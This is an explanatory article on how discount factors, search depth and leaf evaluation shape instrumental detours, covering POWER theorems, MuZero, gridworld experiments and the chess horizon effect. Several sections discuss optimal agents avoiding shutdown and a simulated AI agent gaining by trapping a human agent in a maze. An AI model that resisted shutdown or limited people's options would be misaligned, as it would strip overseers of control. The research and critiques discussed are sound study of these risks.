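# How planning depth and search horizon affect the appearance of instrumental subgoals

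## What instrumental subgoals, planning depth and horizon are

A planning agent, such as a chess program, the controller of a self-driving truck or a person planning a trip, chooses its actions by working out where they would lead. It can pursue its goal directly, or it can first secure something that makes the goal easier to reach, such as money, a tool, safety, information, open options or time to think. An instrumental subgoal is anything an agent pursues because it helps with the goal, not because it brings reward in itself. A detour gives up immediate progress toward the goal to secure an instrumental subgoal. How readily an agent takes detours depends partly on what its environment offers and partly on how it plans: how far ahead it looks, how much weight it gives to later rewards, and how well it judges the situations where it stops looking ahead.

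The best-known claim about such subgoals is the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless something explicitly counteracts these "drives". Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these values. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

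Even if a subgoal would help an agent, whether the agent will pursue it is open to dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims and argues that the second is much harder to establish because agents have several goals at once. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and finds at least some truth in the thesis, but also proves that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals.

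Even an agent with a single goal and no scruples might not pursue something useful, because it may be too far out of the way. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of a student who can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. The trade school keeps more careers available, so it has more POWER (a measure of how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals). Yet if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is right in two cases out of three. Even when a detour is worthwhile, the agent must recognise this and care enough about delayed rewards to take it. Bostrom notes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, and that an agent with a very high discount rate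 may see little point in investing.

### A tool three steps away

A small example shows these conditions in numbers. An agent earns 1 unit of reward for each step of work. It can instead spend 3 steps fetching a better tool. Those steps earn nothing, but every step of work afterward earns 2 units. If the agent turns back before it has the tool, it must start fetching again from the beginning. Holding the tool earns nothing, so fetching it is purely instrumental.

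Over *d* steps, direct pursuit yields *d* and the detour to fetch the tool yields 2(*d* − 3), so the two are equal at 6 steps. Whether the agent fetches the tool therefore depends on its "horizon", but researchers use that word for at least four different quantities, and changing any one of them alone can change the agent's choice.

Horizon can mean the length of the episode or task, which is a fact about the world. *Decision-Theoretic Planning (2011)* uses "the problem's horizon" in this sense, and it may be finite or infinite. If the task ends after 5 steps, direct pursuit is better, with 5 against the detour's 4. If it ends after 10, the detour is better, with 14 against 10.

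The discount factor, γ, is part of the agent's objective. It is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a reward by it once for each step of delay, so a reward *k* steps away counts for γᵏ of its undiscounted value. On an endless task, direct pursuit is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The detour yields twice that stream three steps late, so it is worth 2γ³/(1 − γ). The detour is better when 2γ³ exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.79. An agent that calculates perfectly will therefore pursue reward directly if its γ is 0.7 and take the detour if its γ is 0.9.

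Many authors convert γ into a number of steps, the effective horizon, by computing 1/(1 − γ), as *POMRL (2022)* does. This gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It is a rule of thumb, and later steps still count. At γ = 0.9 the first 10 steps carry only about 65 per cent of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that contains all but a fraction ε of the weight, which is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 5 per cent. Discounting can also represent something other than impatience. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* points out that it suits a process that may stop at any step with probability 1 − γ, for instance because a robot breaks down. On that reading, the threshold in the example means that fetching the tool is worthwhile unless the chance of the job ending at any given step is above about 21 per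 cent.

Heavy discounting removes real detours in the same way. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs (2026)* compared a planner that counted only reward with one that also valued information, on problems where an agent can make observations before it commits. At γ = 0.9 the planners behaved identically on the two problems that required several observations, because the effective horizon was shorter than the number of observations needed. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other.

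Search depth is the number of future steps a planner explicitly examines before it chooses. It describes the agent's calculation, not the task or the agent's values. A planner that stops searching before the task ends must score the situation it has reached, and that score stands in for everything that would follow. The score is called the leaf evaluation, because the end points of a search tree are its leaves, and the simplest choice is zero. If every leaf scores zero and there is no discounting, a search of depth 5 favours work by 5 to 4, depth 6 gives a tie at 6, and depth 7 favours the tool by 8 to 7.

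The last quantity is computation, and the amount needed to search deeper depends on the number of choices at each step. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that examines every line needs about 30 times as much computation for each extra ply (one player's move). In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a program would have to examine 10¹²⁰ variations to play out every line of a typical game.

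Discounting and depth are the easiest of the four to confuse, since both make an agent look "short-sighted". The discount factor says how much the distant future matters to the agent. Search depth limits what the agent can work out about that future. In the tool example, on an endless task and with leaves at zero, they combine as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Smallest search depth at which fetching wins |
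|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 3 steps | none |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 17 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 8 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 7 |

At γ = 0.7, the agent correctly skips the tool at any search depth, because the detour is worth less to it than working without the tool. At γ = 0.8 the detour is slightly better, but later gains are discounted so heavily that the search must look 17 steps ahead before they make up for the three steps without reward. An agent with γ = 0.8 and a search depth of 10 therefore keeps working without the tool. This is a calculation error, though a small one, since it gets a value of 5 where 5.12 was available. A more patient agent needs less depth to reach the right answer.

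The literature does not always distinguish planning depth from horizon. In *On shallow planning under partial observability (2024)*, "shallow" planning means planning with a low discount factor, γ. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning (2018)* describes planning with a smaller γ than the one used to evaluate the agent's performance, because distant predictions from an imperfect model are unreliable. Since this smaller γ is meant to compensate for model error, it reveals little about the agent's objective.

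### Minimax, tree search and replanning

Unlike the agent in the tool example, a player in a two-player game has an opponent. The classic method for such games is minimax, which Shannon set out for chess. The program lists its own moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on down to a fixed depth, and scores the final positions. It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent always chooses the move with the lowest score and that the program chooses the one with the highest. A move's best outcome therefore doesn't count in its favour if the opponent can prevent it. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, with three possible replies to each. The worst replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and counts on +1.

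Minimax uses as much computation on bad lines of play as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead grows its tree unevenly, one sampled line at a time. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives a full description of one example, MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned its own model of each game. Each pass of MuZero's search, called a simulation, does the following:

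1. Select. Starting from the present situation, the program follows the tree downwards, at each point taking the action *a* with the highest value of Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*)). Q is the average result of that action so far, P is a neural network's prior guess that the action is good, N(*a*) counts earlier visits to it and N counts visits to all the actions together. The factor *c* starts near 1.25 and grows slowly. Actions with few visits get a bonus, which fades as the visits accumulate.
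2. Evaluate. On reaching a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it and obtains a score *v* for it from the network.
3. Back up. The program passes the result back along the line. For a line of *n* steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ, that result is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ*v*, and it enters the running average of every action on the way, counted from that action onwards.

The last term, γⁿ*v*, is the leaf evaluation, which stands in for everything after step *n*. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search (2021)*, older versions of MCTS obtain *v* by playing random moves to the end of the game.

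MCTS averages the returns of its simulations, so when it runs only a few, a sound detour can look bad even if every leaf score is exact. Suppose 10 steps remain in the tool example. One simulation starts with a step of work and returns 13, and another starts with a step towards the tool and returns 14. A third starts towards the tool, goes back to work, and returns 11. The average for fetching the tool is now 12.5, below the 13 for working. Further simulations that continue to the tool raise this average again, so which action looks better depends on how much computation the agent uses as well as on the depth of its longest line.

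MuZero's settings also show how much the four "horizons" can differ within a single system. On Atari video games, its discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. It ran 50 simulations per search, and since each simulation adds one position to the tree, no line could be more than 50 steps deep. A game could last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. Calling such a system "long-horizon" or "short-horizon" tells readers very little unless the writer specifies which number is meant.

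Most planners of this sort take only the first action of the plan they find, observe what happened, and search again. MuZero runs a new search at every decision, and engineers call the same scheme model predictive control. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a truck on a simulated highway, where replanning corrects for cars that did not move as predicted. But replanning does not make up for a search that is too short. An agent that searches to depth 5 and values the leaves at zero calculates that it will get 5 units by working without the tool and 4 by fetching it first. It gets the same result at the next step, because the edge of its search moves forward with it. On a 100-step job it never fetches the tool and ends with 100 units, when 194 were available.

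### What a leaf evaluation can replace

An agent with a perfect leaf evaluation hardly needs to search. Shannon made the point with Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, for which a simple rule tells whether any position is won or lost. A machine that has such a rule looks one move ahead, picks a move that leads to a won position, and never goes wrong. Hamze and colleagues state the general version: if the score at the end of the search equals the true optimal value of everything afterwards, then any search depth from one step upwards gives the optimal action. (The discounting has to match throughout, and there must be no further constraints beyond the edge of the search.)

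In the tool example with 10 steps left, a one-step search compares working with moving towards the tool. If the agent works, it gains 1 unit and has 9 steps left. The best use of those steps is to fetch the tool, which yields 12 more units, for a total of 13. If the agent moves towards the tool first, it gains nothing for 3 steps and then 2 units on each of the remaining 7, for a total of 14. It therefore starts towards the tool immediately. The search needed a depth of 7 to make the same choice when it valued leaves at zero.

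A wrong leaf evaluation can produce the same behaviour when that behaviour is a mistake. With 5 steps left, direct pursuit is the better choice because it yields 5, while fetching the tool first yields 4. If the leaf evaluation overrates the tool by 2, a one-step search scores fetching at 6 and chooses it. Searches to depth 2, 3 or 4 give the same totals of 6 and 5, because the inflated score is still added at the end of the fetching line. The error disappears only at depth 5, where the search reaches the end of the job and needs no leaf score.

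Chess has no exact rule for scoring a position, so designers write approximate ones. Shannon's sample formula gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5 and a pawn 1, and adds 0.1 for each legal move a side has, a count called mobility. Ten extra moves are therefore worth as much as a pawn. Neither queens nor mobility win a game by themselves, so a program that protects them is pursuing instrumental subgoals. But it may not have discovered their usefulness by search, because the designer wrote their value into the leaf score, the score given to positions where the search stops. This score can also be wrong if the program applies it at a bad moment. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, it is off by a whole queen. This weakness makes possible the horizon effect, an error in which a program chooses moves that push a bad outcome just past the point where its search stops.

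Experiments with real controllers show the same trade-off between search depth and evaluation. In a collision-avoidance task in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control (2021)*, a controller that looked 5 steps ahead stayed still in front of large obstacles instead of going round them. As in the tool problem, the detour had an immediate disadvantage, and its benefit came after the fifth step. Adding a learned value function at the leaves helped to some extent, and a 10-step search did best among the fixed depths. Longer searches gained less from the value function, as one would expect if the two partly serve the same purpose. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control (2025)* found the converse on a robot arm, where a longer search made up for errors in the learned values. Hamze and colleagues' truck looked only three steps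 ahead, but with learned leaf values it had no collisions and the lowest cost of all the configurations they compared, including one with leaf values set to zero.

The leaf values need not even describe good play. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, took 155 standard test environments, all without chance events, and computed for every action how well an agent would do on average if it moved at random ever after. In 104 of them, always taking the action with the best such average is optimal. One step of lookahead on top of a very crude evaluation is enough there; in the other 51 it is not. (Their "effective horizon" is a further use of the term. It measures roughly how many steps of search an environment demands when random play scores the leaves, and has nothing to do with 1/(1 − γ).)

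You therefore can't tell how far ahead an agent searched just from seeing it go towards the tool. A seven-step search with leaf values set to zero sends it there, and so does a one-step search with exact leaf values. With five steps left, a one-step search with inflated leaf values also sends it there, but the trip is then a mistake. Depth and leaf evaluation can substitute for each other, so search depth alone doesn't determine whether an agent will take a detour or whether it should.

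## Perfect planners in gridworlds with different discount factors

An agent that plans without error takes a detour only when the detour is worth taking by its own standards. Those standards depend on the discount factor γ, which sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. If two such agents face the same environment and the same rewards but choose differently, the difference comes from γ. Researchers can study these agents in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves from cell to cell, because a computer can work out the best action in every cell exactly.

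Formally, a gridworld is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s) for being in state s. A policy assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

### The definition of POWER

In everyday speech, a powerful person is one who could achieve many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a formula. For a state s and a discount factor γ,

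POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, the largest discounted total reward that an agent with reward function R can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control it. The remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. E averages the result over many possible reward functions. In each case the agent knows which reward function it has and plans perfectly for it.

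Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one forever, it gets the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. With three states the average is 3/4, and with *n* it is *n*/(*n* + 1).

POWER doesn't always rise with patience. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is or step into a neighbouring state, which it must leave at once. The POWER of its position is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 for a very impatient agent to 7/12 for a very patient one, because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only on every other step. Counting the states within reach would not show this decline. It would also require choosing how many steps to count, whereas the agent's γ sets the horizon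 for POWER.

### One room or a choice of three

A small example shows how γ changes what an optimal agent does. An agent stands between two doors. The left door leads to room A. The right door leads to a corridor, C, from which the agent can enter one of three rooms, B1, B2 or B3. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever. Each of these five places has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

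Going left gives the agent A's reward on every step. Going right gives it C's reward once and then M, the highest reward among the B rooms, on every later step. The average reward, weighted by the discount factor γ, is A for going left and (1 − γ)C + γM for going right.

When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. The agent compares the rewards at A and C, and each is larger for half of all reward functions. When γ is close to 1, the corridor's reward hardly matters, and the agent heads for whichever of the four rooms has the highest reward. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the right-hand door, so going right is optimal for three quarters of all reward functions.

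If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that A falls below any number x in that range is x. The share of reward functions that favour the right door therefore equals the average of (1 − γ)C + γM, which is 1/2 + γ/4. If the corridor is *k* cells long, the share is 1/2 + γᵏ/4.

| Discount factor γ | Right door optimal, corridor of 1 cell | Right door optimal, corridor of 10 cells |
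|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 58.7% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 72.6% |

An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore has a clear tendency to go right if the rooms are near, but only a weak one if they are ten cells farther away.

These percentages are net figures. As γ rises from near 0 to near 1, 30 per cent of reward functions switch from left to right. In these cases the corridor is worse than room A but one of the B rooms is better, so the patient agent takes a true detour, accepting a lower reward now for a higher one later. Another 5 per cent switch from right to left, because the corridor is better than A but none of the rooms behind it is as good as A. The other 65 per cent lead to the same door at both extremes.

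Even the patient agent doesn't value having a choice for its own sake, since it knows its reward function, goes to one particular room and never uses the other two. But an agent that had to pick a door before learning its rewards would go right at any γ above 0, because the one-cell corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and room A has a POWER of 1/2. POWER measures how good a position is for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal, while most optimal agents in these models already know theirs.

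### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues extend this kind of counting to a large class of environments by swapping rewards between states. If A is the best of the four rooms under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of B1, B2 or B3 gives a reward function for which the best room lies to the right. Every reward function that sends a patient agent left therefore has three counterparts that send it right. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action when, for any set of rewards, at least as many of the ways to assign those rewards to the states favour that action as favour the alternative. The claim doesn't depend on rewards being evenly spread or independent.

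They prove two main results, one of which holds at every γ. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and everything the agent could do after the poorer action has an exact copy, under some relabelling of states, among the things it could do after the richer one. Then the richer action leads to at least as much POWER, and it is optimal for most reward functions in the sense just described. The copy has to match step by step, a strict condition that the two doors do not meet, because the agent settles in room A after one step but needs at least two to settle in a B room.

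The other result drops this condition but requires a very patient agent, one that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the state or cycle of states in which the agent ends up, not on the route there. If one action gives access to a larger set of these final states or cycles than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Where the advantage is strict, it also holds for every γ sufficiently close to 1, though how close depends on the environment.

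An early version of the paper applies the argument to being switched off. In a small textbook gridworld, the agent could settle in any of 11 states, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, each state is equally likely to be the best, so a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown for 10 out of 11 reward functions. The fraction stays the same even if avoiding shutdown takes a long series of preventive steps, because a finite delay hardly matters to such an agent. An impatient agent would often find those steps not worth taking.

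The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent can fully observe the current state. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

An optimal agent also does not always choose the option with more POWER, because it takes a detour only for options that it will use. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for two thirds. The student choosing between college and trade school in the previous section faced the same odds.

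### POWER in a maze

Calculating POWER for a whole environment shows where the useful positions are and how they move as γ changes. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo did this for several gridworlds. They drew many random reward functions, giving each cell an independent reward between 0 and 1. For each function they found the optimal policy by value iteration, which recalculates the value of every cell from its neighbours until the values stop changing. Harris describes agents as having long or short "planning horizons", but every agent in the experiments plans perfectly and the term refers only to γ.

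The main example is a maze of 31 cells. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and all junctions have roughly the same value. This follows from the formula, because an agent this impatient cares almost only about the best cell it can occupy on its next step. At a dead end it can stay or leave, so POWER is about 2/3. In a corridor it has three options, which raises POWER to about 3/4, and at a three-way junction it has four, which raises it to about 4/5.

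Harris then compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent may need at least 10 steps to reach the best cell from one, but never more than 7 from the other, near the middle of the maze. The two are equally good for an impatient agent, but a patient agent does better at the central one. As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest POWER moved from the many local junctions to a few cells in the centre. The same pattern appeared in an irregular gridworld with 220 cells.

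This result is easy to overstate because Harris rescaled the colours of the heat maps at each γ, so the maps show how the cells rank by POWER but not how much they differ. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells in the maze can therefore differ by no more than 0.01. At γ = 0.01, a dead end and a junction differ by about 0.13. The patient agent has a clearer preference for the centre of the maze over other junctions, but it loses very little by starting from a poor cell, because it can walk to a better one and has plenty of time to benefit.

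The maps also don't show agents travelling to the centre. An optimal agent in the maze knows which cells are rewarding and heads for them, passing through the middle only if it is on the way. A reader asked Harris why one should average over reward functions, since a machine built only to make paperclips could be very powerful and useless for anything else. Harris replied that such a machine would probably first accumulate POWER, reaching a state equally useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins, and then use it to make paperclips. Harris proposed testing this by recording an agent's POWER at each step of its path and checking whether it rises and then falls, but had not yet run the experiment.

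### A second agent in the maze

A patient agent may also gain from limiting what others can do. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) put an agent H, representing a human, and an agent A, representing a powerful AI, in the same maze. They trained H first, froze its policies, and then trained A to respond optimally to each one. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior is effectively fixed. It also means H can't learn to avoid what A does.

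The two agents had statistically unrelated goals, but each agent's reward depended on the whole state, which consisted of both agents' positions. Each agent therefore had some interest in where the other was, even when they couldn't physically affect each other. Harris and Suo calculated both agents' POWER in every state and measured the correlation between the two agents' values. A negative correlation means that states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They did this once with the agents allowed to share a cell and once without.

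| Correlation between the agents' POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Forbidding impatient agents to share a cell reduced the conflict. Adjacent agents now blocked each other, so both had less POWER in those states and did better at a distance. In one pair of states, H had originally had a POWER of 0.680 with A beside it in a corridor and 0.653 with A further off at a junction. Under the new rule the order reversed, with 0.640 when adjacent and 0.651 when distant.

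For patient agents, the same rule increased the conflict because it allowed A to trap H. The maze has a dead-end corridor at its upper right, and an agent standing at the entrance can keep the other one inside. A's POWER was highest, and H's was unusually low, in states where H was in that corridor and A was close enough to block the exit.

Here A gains the option to trap H, though it may never use it. To block the corridor, A would have to stand at the entrance and give up its own freedom of movement. Harris noted in a later discussion that A's POWER was higher when it kept its own options open than when it confined H. The option is valuable because, for some of A's possible goals, the best outcome requires H to stay where it is.

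Harris and Suo also report that the advantage appeared quite suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9 and was not visible below that, but they describe this as an anecdotal observation and did not publish the data. Patience made a particular opportunity in this maze worth having, but their published figures don't show that it makes agents more competitive in general. When the agents could share a cell, the more patient pair had less conflict, and when they couldn't, the correlation was −0.45 for both pairs.

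### Paying for information

In these gridworlds the agent always knows where it is and what everything is worth. Many real detours serve to find such things out. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, whose comparison of two planners came up in the previous section, varied γ over 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1.0 on three problems of this kind. In each, the agent can pay for as many noisy observations as it likes before making one final choice:

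- In Tiger, the agent chooses between two options, gaining 10 for the right one and losing 100 for the wrong one. An observation costs 1 and is correct 85 per cent of the time.
- In Diagnosis, it must identify one of four conditions, gaining 10 if it is right and losing 50 if it is wrong. It has two different tests, which cost 1 each and are 80 per cent accurate.
- In Bandit, it picks one of four arms. The best pays 10 and the others pay 1. Inspecting an arm costs 0.5 and is 80 per cent accurate.

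The planner that counted only reward gathered information only as a means to reward, while the other planner's bonus for information made it partly an end in itself. The table shows the average number of observations each planner made over 500 runs per setting.

| Problem and planner | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, reward only | 2.75 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 4.09 |
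| Tiger, information bonus | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 4.21 |
| Diagnosis, reward only | 5.88 | 6.04 | 5.77 | 5.83 |
| Diagnosis, information bonus | 5.82 | 6.08 | 9.88 | 9.74 |
| Bandit, reward only | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.38 | 3.49 |
| Bandit, information bonus | 2.06 | 2.06 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

The planner with the information bonus showed the largest increases between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. These came from its objective together with its patience, so they aren't evidence about instrumental subgoals. The reward-only planner is the relevant case, and patience affected it less. At higher γ, it made about 50 per cent more observations on Tiger and about two thirds more on Bandit, where its success rate rose from 64 to 70 per cent. On Diagnosis, it made about six observations at every γ.

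Cooper and Velasquez explain the jump by the length of the effective horizon, but this fits the results only loosely. At γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is 20 steps, and no planner averaged more than 10 observations on any of these problems. Discounting of the final reward explains the jump more directly, because each extra observation delays that reward by one step. If the reward is 10, the delay lowers its value by 1 at γ = 0.9, which equals the penalty for a test in Diagnosis and is twice the penalty for an inspection in Bandit. At γ = 0.99 the delay lowers it by 0.1, so a patient agent can gain from observations that add only a little certainty.

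The discount factor may have had so little effect on Diagnosis because the planners' search depth is limited. They calculate exactly but are not perfect planners, since in the main experiments they search only 6 steps ahead on Tiger, 3 on Diagnosis and 2 on Bandit. A 3-step search can't account for the full benefit of a long series of tests, however much weight the planner gives to future rewards. Separating the effects of discount factor and search depth would require varying both in the sweep.

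### Random goals and trained agents

Critics of the power-seeking theorems mostly accept the mathematics and dispute what it implies about real systems. Their central objection is to averaging over rearrangements of an agent's goal, because, as Thorstad points out, an agent acts on the goal it has. Thorstad imagines an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it would shut itself down. The shuffled goals matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and training doesn't choose goals by shuffling values. Thorstad compares this to helping an old lady across the street instead of robbing her, which isn't a lucky accident just because many possible people have the opposite values.

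This is a strong objection to using the theorems as a forecast. In the two-door example, "three quarters" describes a collection of goals. An agent whose best room is A will go left if it is patient enough, regardless of what agents with other goals would do. But patience still affects what a particular agent does, which can be shown without averaging over goals. If the best room is B2 and the corridor is worse than A, the agent goes left when γ is low and right when it is high. Predicting an agent's choice therefore requires knowing both its goal and its γ.

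Thorstad's second objection is that the count of states depends on how the map is drawn. If the map replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One could then make an agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. Redrawing the map also changes the result for the two doors. If the map divides room A into nine rooms, the right door leads to only three of the twelve rooms, and a patient agent prefers it for a quarter of reward functions instead of three quarters.

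Turner and colleagues anticipated parts of both objections. On the choice of map, they argue that the exact model of a task isn't needed if no reasonable model would make accepting shutdown the usual choice. On the choice of goals, they note that ordinary tasks also give an agent a reason to stay switched on, since a deactivated agent can't clean rooms, make coffee or develop a vaccine. This second reply is more persuasive than the theorem because it is based on goals people might actually give a machine. It supports only a modest conclusion, though, because an agent may need to keep running to make coffee without needing control over anyone else.

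Thorstad argues that the step from keeping options open to taking power from people needs its own argument, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that this step holds. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that advanced agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow doubts that disempowering humanity would help them do so, since it would leave them with fewer others to interact with. An agent that prefers to keep options open also need not prefer to keep as many open as possible.

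Gallow also worries, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, so proving that it is useful tells us nothing. The simplest form of this objection does not apply to POWER. More POWER must be better on average, because it is the average of what an agent could achieve, but the counterexample with 3/4 and 2/3 shows that the option with more POWER can still be the wrong choice for most goals.

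Tarsney defends part of the thesis in a more general setting, with no discounting and with utilities attached only to final outcomes. An agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose a situation that offers every prospect another does, plus some further ones. But most real choices involve giving something up, and then the preferred option can depend on the kind of goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first option, because it guarantees success, while the second succeeds 11 times out of 12. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Neither option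 gives agents more power in general. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for nearly every goal. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed the question about training more directly in a 2023 paper. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that they replaced the set of all possible goals with "training-compatible" goals, which fit the way the agent was trained. They argue that an agent with such a goal "is likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation". Restricting the set removes goals that training would have corrected, but the conclusion is still about a set of goals. Whether it applies to a particular trained agent depends on which of the remaining goals training tends to produce.

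## Chess programs that sacrifice pieces to delay a loss

The gridworld agents in the previous section never took a detour that left them worse off by their own standards, because they calculated the value of every cell exactly. A chess program only estimates the value of the positions where its search stops, so it can give up one piece to protect another and end up losing both. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this error the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to the interaction between how a program scores positions and how it decides when to stop searching.

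The standard example uses the usual piece values: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Suppose a program's queen has no escape and the opponent will capture it on the sixth ply. The program's only way to delay this is to offer a rook, which the opponent takes first, so that the queen falls on the eighth ply instead. The program adds up the material it loses before its search ends:

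| Search depth | Loss counted if it keeps the rook | Loss counted if it gives up the rook | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plies | 0 | 5 | keep the rook |
| 6 plies | 9 | 5 | give up the rook |
| 8 plies | 9 | 14 | keep the rook |

At 6 plies, the program gives up the rook because it counts a loss of 5 instead of 9. It actually loses 14.

The program can repeat this error. By its next turn two plies have passed, so the queen's capture is back on ply six. If the program can delay the capture again by giving up a bishop, it compares a loss of 3 with a loss of 9. The rook is already gone and does not affect the comparison, so the total loss can far exceed the value of the queen. Hyatt (2006), in *Re*, a reply on a computer-chess forum, recalls an old tournament game in which a program had won a piece worth 3 and was about to lose it back. Giving up a pawn to prevent this seemed to leave the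 program 3 − 1 = 2 points ahead. It gave up a pawn, faced the same threat on the next move, and gave up another. Eventually it ran out of pawns and lost the piece as well.

### Berliner's trapped bishop

The best-known real position comes from Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), which considers a program that plays White and searches three plies. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop on the left edge of the board. The bishop can retreat one square diagonally, but then another black pawn advances and traps it. A human player can see that the bishop is lost, and the program's search also finds this if it examines the obvious retreat.

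The program then finds an alternative in which White pushes a centre pawn, attacking a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, which is an even trade. Black does better to capture the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. The search stops after these three plies, just before the black pawn advances to trap the bishop. The program therefore evaluates the line as saving the bishop and losing only a pawn.

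The threat is still there on the next move, so the program gives up a rook for a black bishop, a net loss of 2 points, and again "saves" its own bishop. It has now lost 3 points through the two diversions, as much as the bishop is worth, and it will lose the bishop anyway. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from a clear lead to a hopeless position.

### Taking a gain too early

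Berliner called this useless delay the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which the program takes a gain too early when it could have gained more from it by waiting. He thought other researchers had largely overlooked this second effect.

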